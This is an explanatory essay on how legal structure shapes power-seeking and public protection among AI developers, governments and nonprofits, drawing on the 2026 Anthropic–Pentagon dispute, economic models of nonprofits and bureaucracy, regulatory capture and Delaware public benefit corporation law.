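# Profit-Seeking and Public-Interest Institutions in AI Development: Structure, Power and Governance

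## The claim and the institutions it compares

Private companies build almost all of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Governments buy and regulate those systems, and a charity controls OpenAI, one of the largest developers. A *public-interest institution*, such as a government department or a charity, is a body whose legal purpose is to serve the public. A *profit-seeking firm* is a company whose owners may take its profits, whatever mission it also declares. Most people judge whom to trust by these purposes. On the usual view, the public-interest institution looks after everybody and the firm looks after its owners, so the public should side with the institution when the two disagree about a dangerous technology.

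The opposite claim is that institutions built to serve the public may pursue power, and that firms built to make a profit may protect the public, sometimes from those same institutions. This became a political question in early 2026, when Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, refused to let the US Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense) use Claude for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The department responded by designating Anthropic a supply chain risk, a finding that a supplier endangers national security, which bars it from certain government work.

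Olivier Sylvain is a law professor at Fordham University and a former senior advisor at the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection and competition agency, and so is unlikely to favour large technology firms. Yet Sylvain (2026), in *I've been studying Big Tech for a long time*, a commentary for *Fortune*, captures the claim in describing Anthropic's position. Technology companies had for years used the First Amendment, which protects free speech in the US Constitution, to escape legal accountability, but Anthropic was now using it to defend decisions that "safeguard the public, against the government's wishes". The commentary does not endorse the claim in general. Sylvain found something to admire in the refusal and thought Anthropic was right to sue, but called the episode "a warning" because a company that rules out mass surveillance can later change its mind, as Sylvain had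 seen companies do when their financial incentives shifted.

The Strategist's *Pentagon–Anthropic brawl demands rethink of AI industry*, published by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a defence think tank, argues for the state's side. It argues that companies compete for customers, earn returns for investors and obey regulations, while a state "exists to serve all of its people". It adds that a democratic state also answers to its people, which gives it a legitimacy that no company has. The article defends the Pentagon's position that the company makes the tool and the state decides how to use it, but only for the present level of the technology and only where the military answers to civilian democratic oversight.

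These two statements contradict each other less than they seem to, because Sylvain was describing what a firm did, while the ASPI article concerns who has the right to decide. A firm might protect the public in a particular case even if it should not hold that much power, and a government with the right to decide might decide badly. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Don’t Bet That the Pentagon—or Anthropic—Is Acting in the Public Interest*, trusted neither side and called for renovating democratic structures. Tech Policy Press' *The Anthropic Pentagon Standoff and the Limits of Corporate Ethics* likewise treats judging which companies are better or worse as a distraction from the need for democratic accountability. That may well be the right remedy, but anyone designing it needs to know how the two kinds of institution in fact behave, which this argument leaves open.

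### A weak version and a strong version

The weak version of the claim is that public bodies sometimes grab power and companies sometimes protect the public to their own disadvantage. The strong version is that structure makes both likely. Something about the funding, staffing and oversight of public-interest institutions pushes them towards power, and something about a firm's position pushes it towards protecting people. The strong version doesn't require anyone to act in bad faith. *Structural power-seeking* means regularly acting in ways that increase one's own power, whatever the motive, and officials who sincerely want to defend their country can do it as readily as cynical ones.

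One good case for each half would establish the weak version. Government departments exist to exercise power, so showing that one used power is not enough. A good case must show that an institution took more power than its purpose required when milder means were available. An expert comment from the University of Oxford (2026) describes a possible example. The Pentagon could have ended Anthropic's contract or opened the work to new bids, but it designated the company a supply chain risk instead. The comment interprets this as an attempt to rewrite the terms on which AI companies may do business with the government. However, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), two of three appeal judges held that the department had sufficient grounds to see a national security risk in keeping Claude in its systems. If they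 were right, the department had a lawful security reason for the designation, which weakens the case for calling it a pursuit of power.

Protection by a firm is hard to establish for a different reason, which is that caution can be good for sales. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that the real test comes when the public benefit "becomes costly" (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*). Anthropic's refusal partly passes this test. Sylvain thought the company stood to lose hundreds of millions of dollars, but that this would not hurt it much because most of its business lay outside government. To count as protection, a refusal must also make somebody safer. The Pentagon was finalising an agreement with OpenAI as it acted against Anthropic. If a rival supplies what the first firm withheld, the refusal shows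 good faith but protects nobody. OpenAI said that its contract contained the same safeguards, and if so, the public lost less by the switch.

Establishing the strong version of the claim requires showing that institutions with different structures behave differently, in the predicted direction, when they face similar choices. Anecdotes are not enough, however many there are. The difference should also persist when the people in charge change. If a department's behaviour reverses under a new administration, the explanation is the administration rather than the department's structure. Organisations that changed their legal form offer another kind of evidence, because much else about them stayed the same. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and converted its business into a public benefit corporation in 2025. Elon Musk's company xAI gave up its status as a benefit corporation in May 2024. Even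 these comparisons are hard to interpret, since an organisation may change its form because its aims have already changed.

Someone can also accept the half of the claim that says to distrust governments without accepting the half that says to trust companies. McDonnell and Rozenshtein (2024), in *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance*, accepted a good deal of the case against governments. They wrote that a state caught in a military race over AI might become the most dangerous actor of all and would have little reason to regulate the technology's destructive side. But they also judged ordinary profit-making corporations ill-suited to restraining themselves.

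### Five kinds of institution

The strong version of the claim is about structure, so the relevant differences between the institutions are who appoints their leaders, who may take the surplus (the income left after costs), and who can take the institution, or the people running it, to court.

In an **ordinary company**, shareholders elect the directors, and the directors hire the chief executive. Shareholders receive the surplus as dividends or through a higher share price. Customers, workers and neighbours can sue the company if it breaks a contract or injures them, but only shareholders can go to court over a breach of the directors' *fiduciary duty*, the legal duty of directors or trustees to act for those they serve or for a stated purpose. In Delaware, where most large US companies have their legal home, that duty favours shareholders' returns when profit and safety conflict, though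 McDonnell and Rozenshtein note that judges leave managers considerable discretion to consider social risks. They have less discretion when somebody offers to buy the company. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave Ortutay the example of Musk's 2022 bid for Twitter, which was so high that refusing it would have breached the directors' duties even if they had thought Musk was the wrong person to police a public forum.

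A **public benefit corporation** (PBC) is a for-profit company whose shareholders elect its directors and take its surplus unless its charter provides otherwise. It differs from an ordinary company in its directors' duty. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that the board may pursue shareholders' financial interests together with the interests of people affected by the company's conduct and a public benefit named in its charter. Only shareholders, not the other people affected, can sue over how the directors balance these interests. McDonnell and Rozenshtein concluded that little in the legal form would stop a company from using the public benefit as a pretext.

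A **charity**, which in the United States is usually a nonprofit corporation, has no shareholders, and its board commonly chooses its own successors. It may earn a surplus and pay salaries, but under the *nondistribution constraint* it may not pay that surplus to those who control it and must use the money for its charitable purpose. Because it has no owners who could sue, a state's attorney general is mainly responsible for enforcing that purpose. That is why critics of OpenAI's plans to restructure addressed their letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, recounts the episode in its survey of the companies' legal structures.

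The **purpose trust** is less familiar. Trustees typically look after property for named people, such as somebody's grandchildren, but in a purpose trust they hold it for an aim. The document that creates the trust sets out how to choose them, and nobody may take a surplus for private use. Because there is no named beneficiary to enforce the trust in court, the document or a judge has to name someone who can. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is the relevant example. Its sitting trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company, and Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes all five trustees as "financially disinterested". The trust's main asset is a share that carries votes but no money.

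Elected politicians choose the leaders of a **government department**. In the United States, the president nominates the head and the Senate confirms the choice. A department has no owners and makes no profit. Congress grants its budget, and unspent money generally returns to the Treasury. People harmed by a department can ask a court to strike down an unlawful act. Anthropic went to two courts to challenge Pentagon designations made under two separate legal powers. A federal judge in California found one designation unlawful in August 2026 (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The appeals court in Washington upheld the other in September (Reuters, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*). A citizen who thinks a department's policy is dangerous but has not been harmed by it will seldom get a hearing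 in court and has to rely on elections.

Comparing these forms complicates the ASPI article's argument. The legitimacy it claims for the state comes from voters, but of the five kinds of institution, only the department answers to them, and only indirectly. Charities and purpose trusts are also public-interest institutions, but their boards and trustees answer to neither voters nor investors. McDonnell and Rozenshtein thought that self-selecting nonprofit boards might have a severe accountability problem for this reason. A democratic mandate therefore cannot justify giving such a board power over AI.

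### The leading developers

The table gives the legal form of six leading AI developers as of December 2026. Its last column names any *mission guardian*, a person or body that has no claim on profits and can override investors for the sake of the company's mission.

| Developer | Legal form | Mission guardian |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Delaware PBC; its shares trade on Nasdaq | Long-Term Benefit Trust |
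| OpenAI | PBC (OpenAI Group PBC); not yet on a stock exchange | OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit |
| Google DeepMind | Part of Google, an ordinary for-profit company | None |
| Meta | Ordinary for-profit company | None |
| xAI, now SpaceXAI | Part of SpaceX, a Texas corporation with publicly traded shares | None |
| DeepSeek (China) | Ordinary for-profit company | None |

Several of the table's entries are recent. Anthropic priced its initial public offering on November 18, with trading due to begin the next day (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI filed confidential papers for a listing in June, but *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (O'Brien, 2026) quotes the company as undecided on timing. xAI merged with SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, early in the year and became SpaceXAI in July, according to *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (Moon, 2026). Its state of incorporation comes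 from SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The table covers only *formal control*, the power that law or a charter gives, and leaves out *informal control*, which comes from holding what a company needs, such as money, staff or computing capacity.

Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies at the centre of most arguments about profit and safety, are unusual because both are PBCs under mission guardians, so neither is purely a profit-driven firm. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the trust has the general power to elect a majority of the board, and a company belonging to the seven co-founders has 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Investors who buy shares on the exchange therefore cannot outvote the trust or the founders' company on those decisions. OpenAI's guardian, the Foundation, fits the definition only loosely. It held shares worth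 about $130 billion after the 2025 reorganisation, so it grows richer as the company does, although its directors may not pay that wealth to themselves.

This limits what either company's conduct can prove. When Anthropic turns down a contract on safety grounds, the cause may be a commercial bet on its reputation, the founders' convictions or the influence of its trust, and only the first would support the idea that profit-seeking protects the public. Likewise, because a charity controls OpenAI, critics of nonprofits can cite a lapse there with as much justification as critics of profit.

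Google, Meta and xAI are closer to the pure case but don't fully fit it. Musk holds 84% of the votes at SpaceX, according to *AI*, a newsletter post on the company's merger talks with Tesla (Parekh, 2026). An owner with that many votes can spend the firm's money on aims other than profit, and the other shareholders cannot outvote that owner.

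## How profit, mission and power shape an institution's choices

An institution's legal form determines who runs it and who may take its surplus. Since the 1960s, economists have tried to work out how far these rules could change its conduct even if everyone inside it were equally selfish. The strong version of the claim that legal form shapes conduct depends on their theories, which derive behaviour from structure rather than character. The theories give different reasons to distrust owners, who may keep the money they save, and officials, who may not.

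### Sellers who may not keep the profit

In 1980 the legal scholar Henry Hansmann published the best-known theory of nonprofits, which *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise* (Hwang and Lund, 2025) still calls the leading one. A family that pays for a parent's nursing care, or a donor who pays for famine relief abroad, cannot easily check what the money bought. If the seller's owners may keep whatever they save, they have a reason to deliver less than they promised. Hansmann called this problem contract failure. A nonprofit may not distribute its profits to the people who control it, and this nondistribution constraint weakens their reason to underdeliver, so buyers who cannot judge quality are safer with a nonprofit.

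*Not-for-profit entrepreneurs* (Glaeser and Shleifer, 2001) turned the idea into a short model. An entrepreneur sells one unit of a good, collects the price, and only then chooses its quality, q. The buyer cannot prove poor quality in court. Producing quality q costs c(q), and each further unit of quality costs more than the last. Skimping on quality also causes the entrepreneur non-monetary harm, such as a bad conscience or a damaged reputation, and each extra unit of quality reduces that harm by b.

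In a for-profit firm, the entrepreneur keeps each dollar saved, so they raise quality only until the next unit costs b dollars, which gives the condition c′(q) = b. In a nonprofit, the entrepreneur can enjoy a surplus only as perquisites, such as better offices or shorter days. These are worth a fraction d of what they cost, so the condition becomes d × c′(q) = b. Since d is less than 1, the nonprofit produces higher quality. If c′(q) equals q, b is 10 and d is one half, the firm stops at a quality of 10 and the nonprofit at 20, even though both entrepreneurs have the same motives.

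Buyers foresee this and pay the nonprofit more. A selfish entrepreneur will therefore choose the nonprofit form when the gain from reassuring buyers exceeds the loss from taking profits as perquisites. That loss is (1 − d) times the profit, so it grows with profit, and Glaeser and Shleifer concluded that a very profitable firm is unlikely to be a nonprofit. Leading AI developers hope for enormous profits, so the model implies that the nonprofit form should be rare and under strain in their industry. The commitment also fails if the entrepreneur can collect the money as a nonprofit, convert to a company and then pocket it, so it depends heavily on the terms of any conversion, such as OpenAI's.

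Legal scholars have disputed how much contract-failure theory explains. *Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations*, an early reply to Hansmann in the *Michigan Law Review*, accepted contract failure as an explanation of donors' behavior but not of customers'. *Rethinking the contract-failure theory* (2026), in the *American Business Law Journal*, concludes that nonprofits are not generally more trustworthy, and rejects comparing what nonprofit and for-profit managers stand to gain by cheating. This objection has force, because a manager with little to gain will still cheat if the risk is even smaller.

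In *The Governance of Not-For-Profit Firms*, Glaeser (2002) pointed out that nonprofits lack the powerful shareholders and takeover threats that discipline company managers, and that their boards rarely answer to anyone outside. He expected nonprofits to drift towards serving their own staff, and saw signs that elite workers had captured hospitals, museums, universities and the church. In an AI nonprofit, the elite workers are researchers, many of whom want to build the most advanced systems they can.

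The protection described by the theory also extends only to people who can choose whom to deal with. Bystanders harmed by an AI system didn't choose its developer and don't pay extra for care, so a developer wins no business by adopting a form that protects them. The nondistribution constraint still reduces the reward for saving money at their expense. But if the people in charge care about neither strangers nor their own reputations, b is zero, and both forms produce the same low quality in the model.

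### Cutting costs and improving quality

Hansmann's theory leaves out the possibility that firms are better at finding improvements. *The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) includes it in a model of whether a government should run a service such as a prison itself or hire a contractor. A manager can put effort e into cutting costs, for instance by hiring cheaper guards, but this also lowers quality in ways the contract does not mention. The manager can also put effort i into improving quality. The money saved is s(e), the harm done by the saving is h(e), and the value of the improvement after its cost is g(i). Each unit of effort costs 1.

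| | Cost cutting stops where | Improvement stops where |
|---|---|---|
| Best for society | s′ − h′ = 1 | g′ = 1 |
| Private contractor | s′ = 1 | ½ g′ = 1 |
| Public manager | ½ λ (s′ − h′) = 1 | ½ λ g′ = 1 |

The contractor can cut costs without asking anyone, keeps the whole saving and ignores the harm. The contractor earns money from an improvement only if the government agrees to pay for it, and the model assumes that they split the gain equally. A public manager needs approval for both kinds of change, and so has to take the harm into account, but receives at most half the gain from either. The share of an idea's value that the government cannot obtain without that manager is λ, a number between 0 and 1. Managers who are easy to replace have a low λ and so have little reason to develop ideas.

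The contractor therefore cuts costs too far and improves quality too little, while the public manager does too little of both. Costs are always lower under the contractor, but quality can be higher or lower. Hart and colleagues found public provision clearly better only when cost cutting destroys almost as much value as it saves and either quality improvements matter little or public employees have nearly as much reason as contractors to make them. This gives defenders of AI companies a real argument, because methods for making models safer are improvements that somebody has to invent.

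Competition also strengthens the case for private provision. If customers can judge quality and switch between many suppliers, a supplier loses money whenever it cuts costs in ways that harm quality, and private provision gives the best possible result. An AI company's customers can tell whether a model writes good code, but they can't tell how likely it is to help a stranger build a weapon, and most of the harm would fall on other people.

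Two of the model's assumptions matter for dangerous technology. The first is that the politician wants only what is good for society. When Hart and colleagues relaxed this, a corrupt politician privatised too much, because a future owner can afford a larger bribe than a warden whom the government may dismiss. A politician who depended on public-sector unions privatised too little. The second assumption is that cutting a cost never does more harm than it saves. Hart and colleagues noted that one could analyse the opposite case, which is the main worry in AI safety.

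### When profit protects outsiders

Suppose a safety test costs $50 million and lowers the chance of a $20 billion accident by one percentage point. The test is worth $200 million to society (1% of $20 billion), four times its cost. A company that would bear 10% of the harm gains only $20 million from the test, so it would skip the test if it cared only about profit. It would run the test if it expected to bear more than 25% of the harm, because its gain would then exceed the $50 million cost.

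Several things can raise the company's share of the harm. Suppose the 10% comes from lawsuits. If customers would also leave after an accident, and the lost business equaled another 8% of the harm, the test would be worth $36 million to the company, still too little to justify running it. If researchers would resign too, and replacing them cost a further 10%, the company's share would reach 28%. The test would then be worth $56 million, and the company would run it out of self-interest alone. These pressures add up, so none has to be strong enough by itself. A stricter liability law could achieve the same result even if no customers or staff left.

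Bankruptcy limits how much liability can deter a company. A company worth $4 billion cannot lose more than $4 billion, however harsh the courts are, so the test is worth at most $40 million to its owners and they will skip it. Full liability persuades owners to test only if they have at least $5 billion to lose, so a small developer with a powerful model is a worse risk than a large one. Competition can also discourage testing. If testing delays a release and loses the company $30 million in sales, the test is worthwhile only if the company bears at least 40% of the harm.

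A nonprofit would not automatically decide better. In Glaeser and Shleifer's terms, its leaders might value a saved dollar at 50 cents, but they would also value a dollar of avoided liability at 50 cents, so leaders who thought only about money would skip the test, as the company does. Nonprofit status makes a difference once conscience or personal reputation enters the decision. If the possible harm weighs on the leaders of both organisations as heavily as a further $20 million, the company weighs $40 million against $50 million and still skips the test. The nonprofit weighs $30 million ($10 million of discounted liability and the full $20 million of conscience) against a discounted cost of $25 million, and runs it. On this reasoning, the nondistribution constraint gives more weight to leaders' existing scruples but can't create them.

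Officials who could order the test have different incentives. They would not pay for it or, in most cases, for the accident, but their reputations may suffer. Cicero Institute's *Squawking & Capture* summarises Clare Leaver's theory that officials with careers to protect distort their decisions to avoid visible public criticism. Such an official would be too strict if an accident would make headlines and delay would go unnoticed, and too lax if a powerful company complained loudly about delay and the danger was obscure.

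### How public bodies come to seek size

Niskanen (1968), in *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy*, proposed that the head of a public bureau tries to maximise its budget. He had worked as an analyst in the US Department of Defense, which he named as an example of a pure bureau. Officials might want salary, reputation, power, jobs to hand out or the ability to change things, and he argued that a larger budget brings more of each. He thought that even officials who cared little for money and wanted to serve the public would try to maximise their budgets, and observed that the most distinguished public servants of recent years had greatly increased theirs.

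A bureau makes the legislature an all-or-nothing offer of its whole output for a single sum. Niskanen assumed that the legislature accepts any package worth at least what it costs. Suppose a service has a total benefit of 100Q − Q² and a total cost of 60Q, where Q is the quantity. The efficient output is 20, where the benefit of a further unit, 100 − 2Q, equals its cost of 60. The bureau keeps expanding until the total benefit only just covers the total cost, at 100Q − Q² = 60Q, or Q = 40.

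| | Output | Total benefit | Total cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient output | 20 | 1,600 | 1,200 | 400 |
| Private monopoly | 10 | 900 | 600 | 300 |
| Niskanen's bureau | 40 | 2,400 | 2,400 | 0 |

The bureau produces every unit as cheaply as possible, but units 21 to 40 cost more than they are worth, which wipes out the whole net benefit of 400. A profit-seeking monopoly produces too little, but still leaves society three quarters of the possible gain. If the unit cost fell to 40, the bureau would stop at 50 units, because the legislature puts no value on more. It would then receive 2,500 for work that costs 2,000, and the spare 500 is what Niskanen called "fat".

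Miller and Moe (1983), in *Bureaucrats, Legislators, and the Size of Government*, objected that Niskanen's legislature behaves irrationally, since it hands over its entire benefit and lets the bureau choose the quantity. In their model, a legislative committee pays a flat price per unit and decides the quantity itself. With the numbers above, the committee buys (100 − p)/2 units at price p. A price of 50 would maximise the bureau's budget but would not cover its unit cost of 60, so the bureau quotes 60, the committee buys 20 units and the loss disappears. A private contractor who knew the committee's demand would quote 80 and sell only 10. Miller and Moe concluded that government grows too large mainly because of how the legislature organises its oversight, and that replacing bureaus with contractors often makes matters worse.

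*The Synergy of Practice and Theory* (Weimer, 2013) recounts that Niskanen later revised his theory and came to think officials care about the gap between their budget and the lowest cost of doing the work. They cannot keep that gap as income, so they take it as perquisites and easier management. The same mechanism protects quality in Glaeser and Shleifer's nonprofit, but in a government agency taxpayers fund these benefits.

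The evidence for the original model is weak. *Budget Maximizing Governmental Agencies* (McGuire, 1981) derived two sets of predictions from it, one about the demand for public services and one about the demand for public workers, and found that existing research supported neither. Weimer calls the results of the first two decades of tests mixed. The political scientist Patrick Dunleavy questioned whether officials want larger organizations at all. He argued that senior officials often prefer to keep the policy decisions and hand routine work to agencies or contractors.

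Dunleavy's objection weakens Niskanen's theory, but officials may still be seeking power, because a small office that sets policy may hold more of it than a large one that delivers services. Niskanen's model explains why a defence department might ask for more money than the country needs. It gives no particular reason to expect the department to fight a supplier over the permitted uses of an AI model, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic. That conflict was about control, which a theory of budgets can explain only if control and budgets rise together.

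### Regulators and the industries they regulate

A regulator can also fail the public by serving the industry it regulates. Stigler (1971), in *The theory of economic regulation*, argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. The state has a power to coerce that no citizen shares, and an industry can profit when the state uses that power on its behalf. Stigler listed four things that industries seek from the state: subsidies, control over the entry of new rivals, measures against substitute products (or in favour of complementary ones), and price-fixing.

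An industry often gains more from keeping out new competitors than from receiving cash. By Stigler's figures, US oil import quotas cost consumers about $5 billion a year, although $2.5 billion in cash would have satisfied the industry just as well. But existing refiners would have had to share a cash subsidy with every newcomer. When Stigler wrote, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, had not allowed any new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. Stigler also found that in the early 1930s US states set looser weight limits for lorries where farmers owned many lorries, where roads were good and where railways carried goods over long distances, which lorries could not yet do well. Texas and Louisiana limited a lorry to 7,000 pounds of cargo if it served two or more railway stations and so competed with the trains, but allowed 14,000 pounds if it served only one.

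Such cases show that capture happens, but not that it is the rule. An article in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, lists overclaiming as the first of Stigler's weaknesses and singles out the words "as a rule". *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (Conversable Economist, 2022) describes a milder version of Stigler's claim, which the economist Sam Peltzman defended. Rules that do protect people can still favour large companies, because those companies can best afford to comply. Proving that a new drug is safe and effective is expensive, and established firms can bear that cost more easily than small innovators can. The bank safety rules of 2010 led many smaller US banks to close.

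An AI licensing rule that required a $50 million test would correct the failure in the earlier example, but it would also shut out any developer without $50 million to spend. A large AI company's support for the rule is therefore little evidence either way about whether the rule is good. Still, regulatory capture is an awkward argument for defenders of companies to use against the state, because in Stigler's account the regulator fails by giving profit-seeking firms what they want.

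### Missions that call for power

Niskanen eventually allowed for another kind of official, the zealot, who wants more of what the bureau produces because they believe in it. Weimer reports that Niskanen considered himself a zealot for efficiency. People who work to prevent AI disasters could also be described as zealots, and Richard Ngo, an AI researcher then at OpenAI, made a related argument about them in 2024.

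Ngo argued that the AI safety community, a loose network of researchers, nonprofits and donors, is structurally power-seeking. It raises a lot of money, seeks influence in governments and companies, prefers to hire and fund people who share its concerns, recruits students, and tries to shape the values of AI systems and keep some research and models unpublished. Ngo did not call its members selfish, and he accepted that getting anything done requires some power-seeking. But he thought the community sought power more than most advocacy groups do because of its outlook. Its members judge actions by their results, which makes power an obvious means. They feel that time is short and that others will act too late, and they focus on a small elite with similar motives.

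Ngo also argued that outsiders cannot check whether someone is gathering power for good reasons, so they judge by the effect on the balance of power and push back whatever the stated motive. He said the results included attacks on billionaire philanthropy and the rise of a movement for faster, open AI development. He expected the struggles to grow as more people realised how valuable control over AI was, and advised the community to inform the public, build institutions that prevent any concentration of power, and stop thinking that it had to ensure a good outcome by itself.

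Some commenters found it glaring that the post did not at first mention Ngo's job at OpenAI, a company they thought was seeking more power than any group in history. Ngo added a disclosure and wrote that people already expect companies to seek power. One commenter replied that much of what Ngo described was an attempt to stop his own employer from gaining power. Another asked for evidence that AI safety groups seek more power than the Sierra Club or the Fabian Society, and Ngo pointed to the community's distinctive traits but gave no measurements. Others complained that the term "power-seeking" was so broad it would cover going to a networking event to find a job.

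A more substantial reply was that asking a government to regulate AI gives power to the government and hardly any to the person who asks. Ngo responded that most proposed rules would have people from the safety community judge which models to allow. Whether they would depends on who staffs the regulator, so appointments deserve close attention. Several commenters also denied that the community was one body, because its factions distrust and sometimes refuse to fund each other. Ngo compared the factions to neighbouring churches, whose differences seem much larger to members than to outsiders.

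The comparison with other movements remains unproven, but Ngo's point about motives does not depend on it. In the hardest case discussed, commenters recalled that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about advanced AI, had once considered using a safe AI system just powerful enough to stop anyone else from building a dangerous one. Defenders said this was far from wanting to rule the world, while critics answered that it required the ability to override every government. For Ngo, the intention made little difference because others would respond to the capability.

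Few organisations go that far, but many could follow the same reasoning in smaller steps. If a developer believes that AI will be safe only if a careful company leads the field, and that it is that company, it needs money, computing capacity and staff for the sake of safety. It needs more of them whenever a rival advances, and a rival with the same belief about itself will respond the same way. Niskanen's bureau stops growing when its budget no longer covers its costs, and a profit-seeking firm stops when another dollar of spending brings back less than a dollar. A developer that weighs its spending against a catastrophe has no such limit in its reasoning. If it estimates the loss at $20 trillion and thinks its lead lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, it can justify spending $200 billion to stay ahead, and a higher estimate of the loss would justify more.

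A developer that believes the public is safer if it leads may be right, if it really is more careful and uses its lead to test for longer or to slow down. But it cannot demonstrate this until it is ahead, and by then others have lost much of their ability to object. Its goal also has no clear end point, unlike a charity's goal of vaccinating a region. The developer could set one by stating in advance when it would stop or share control, and by letting someone else enforce the promise. A defence department that believes it must stay ahead of foreign rivals to keep its country safe has the same problem, so this route to power depends less on an institution's legal form than on its having a goal that never counts as achieved.

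### The case for making safety pay

Some people in AI safety draw the opposite lesson and want more safety work to be done for profit. *Why AI Safety should be for-profit?*, a 2026 essay, argues that companies rarely invest in safety for ethical reasons and instead respond to lawsuits, fines, nervous investors and the fear of losing staff. Its examples include xAI, which restricted its Grok image generator after California's attorney general began investigating sexualised pictures of real people, and the chatbot company Character.AI, which announced new safety features only after bereaved families sued. The essay argues that if harm becomes expensive, companies will emerge to sell protection against it, as they did in cybersecurity.

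This is the earlier calculation about a firm's share of the harm, and it has the same weakness. In both examples the pressure came after people had suffered, which is too late if an accident causes more damage than a company could ever pay for. The essay relies on public policy to create the legal and financial pressure, so its argument for profit depends on an effective state.

Carol, writing for Manifund, a nonprofit platform that channels donations to projects, argues for companies on practical grounds. They can raise capital from investors, pay staff in shares and learn within days whether anybody wants their product, while a nonprofit may wait three to twelve months between fundraising rounds. She estimates that tax deductions stretch a donor's money by up to 59%, but that an extra 10% chance of growing tenfold would be worth more, because it would raise the organisation's expected size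 by 90%. A grantmaker at Longview, which funds AI safety work, replied that the post understated the drawbacks of companies, and that a coming abundance of donations might make this the easiest time yet to found an ambitious nonprofit.

Carol concedes that her argument is limited mainly by the fact that a company earns money only from benefits it can withhold from people who do not pay. Kat Woods, a critic of the 2026 essay who is quoted in it, thinks that nonprofits distort their founders' incentives slightly and companies distort them massively, because customers buy what improves their own lives. Another critic, Marius Hobbhahn, fears that founders will find each small departure from the mission easy to excuse.

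Who pays and who would be harmed therefore matter more than the general merits of profit. A bank that buys software to stop AI-assisted fraud suffers if the software fails, so its supplier has good reason to make it work. But a developer that hires a firm to test its model for dangers to the public would often prefer a quick pass, and the firm wants to be hired again. Diamond sellers face a similar problem, since buyers need to trust whoever grades the stones. The Gemological Institute of America, which does much of that grading, is a nonprofit, and Glaeser and Shleifer supposed this was partly to assure buyers that sellers could not easily corrupt it.

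## What public benefit corporation status requires

A public benefit corporation may pay all its profit to its owners, so it lacks the nondistribution constraint that is supposed to make nonprofits trustworthy. The form changes which interests directors must consider. Delaware introduced it in 2013, and the rules are in one short part of the state's corporation law, Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*. The state's latest revision of that law, Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 8 of the Delaware Code* of June 2026, did not change these rules.

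Most PBCs are private, but nearly two dozen Delaware PBCs trade publicly or plan to, according to the law firm Weil's *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations*. Ortutay names the eyewear company Warby Parker, the insurer Lemonade and the software developer Veeva Systems, all far smaller than Anthropic or OpenAI.

### The purpose and the balance

Under section 362, the company's charter must identify it as a PBC and name at least one specific public benefit. Almost any worthwhile aim qualifies, because a public benefit is a positive effect, or a reduction of a negative one, on a group or interest other than the shareholders in their capacity as shareholders. Scientific and technological effects count. The legal scholar Gad Weiss, in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* (2026), describes Anthropic's chosen benefit as building and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.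 A board could cite that purpose to justify either releasing a powerful model or withholding it.

Section 365 requires directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit in the charter. It doesn't rank these or set a minimum weight for any of them. Suppose again that a safety test costs $50 million, saves the company $20 million in expected liability and is worth $200 million to society. A PBC's directors may run the test and accept a $30 million loss for shareholders. They may also skip it after considering the danger to the public and deciding that the money would do more good elsewhere.

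Directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) satisfy their fiduciary duties if their decision is informed, they have no conflict of interest, and the decision is "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". In July 2026, Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears disputes about companies, applied this test to the sale of a PBC in *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*. As the law firm Sidley's *Court of Chancery Confirms No Price-Maximization Duty on Public Benefit Corporation Directors* (2026) explains, the court took the last condition to exclude only waste, meaning a deal in which the company receives essentially nothing in return. *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (Greco and Guarnera, 2026) compares this protection to the business judgment rule, under which courts defer to the informed decisions of directors with no personal stake.

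Owning shares does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest. A director whose fortune is mostly in the company's stock can therefore help decide how much profit to give up for safety. Unless the charter provides otherwise, directors without a conflict who fail to strike the balance have not acted in bad faith or disloyally. This matters because charters commonly excuse directors from paying damages for honest mistakes, but cannot excuse bad faith or disloyalty. Before 2020, directors had this protection only if the charter granted it, according to another law firm's client note, Potter Anderson's *Delaware Makes it Easier for Corporations to Become Public Benefit Corporations* (2020).

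### What the company must report

At least once every two years, a PBC must send its shareholders a statement about its public benefit and the interests of the people it affects. Section 366 requires the statement to include the objectives the board has set, the standards it has adopted for measuring progress, factual information based on those standards, and an assessment of how well the company has done.

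The board thus chooses both the goal and the measure. An AI company could report how many researchers work on safety, or how many hospitals use its model, and leave out how often the model helped someone plan an attack. The company does not have to publish the statement or have an outsider check it, unless its charter or bylaws require it. Sarah Kreps told Ortutay that people immersed in Silicon Valley, who sincerely believe their work is good for humanity, might not ask the right questions about how to measure public benefit.

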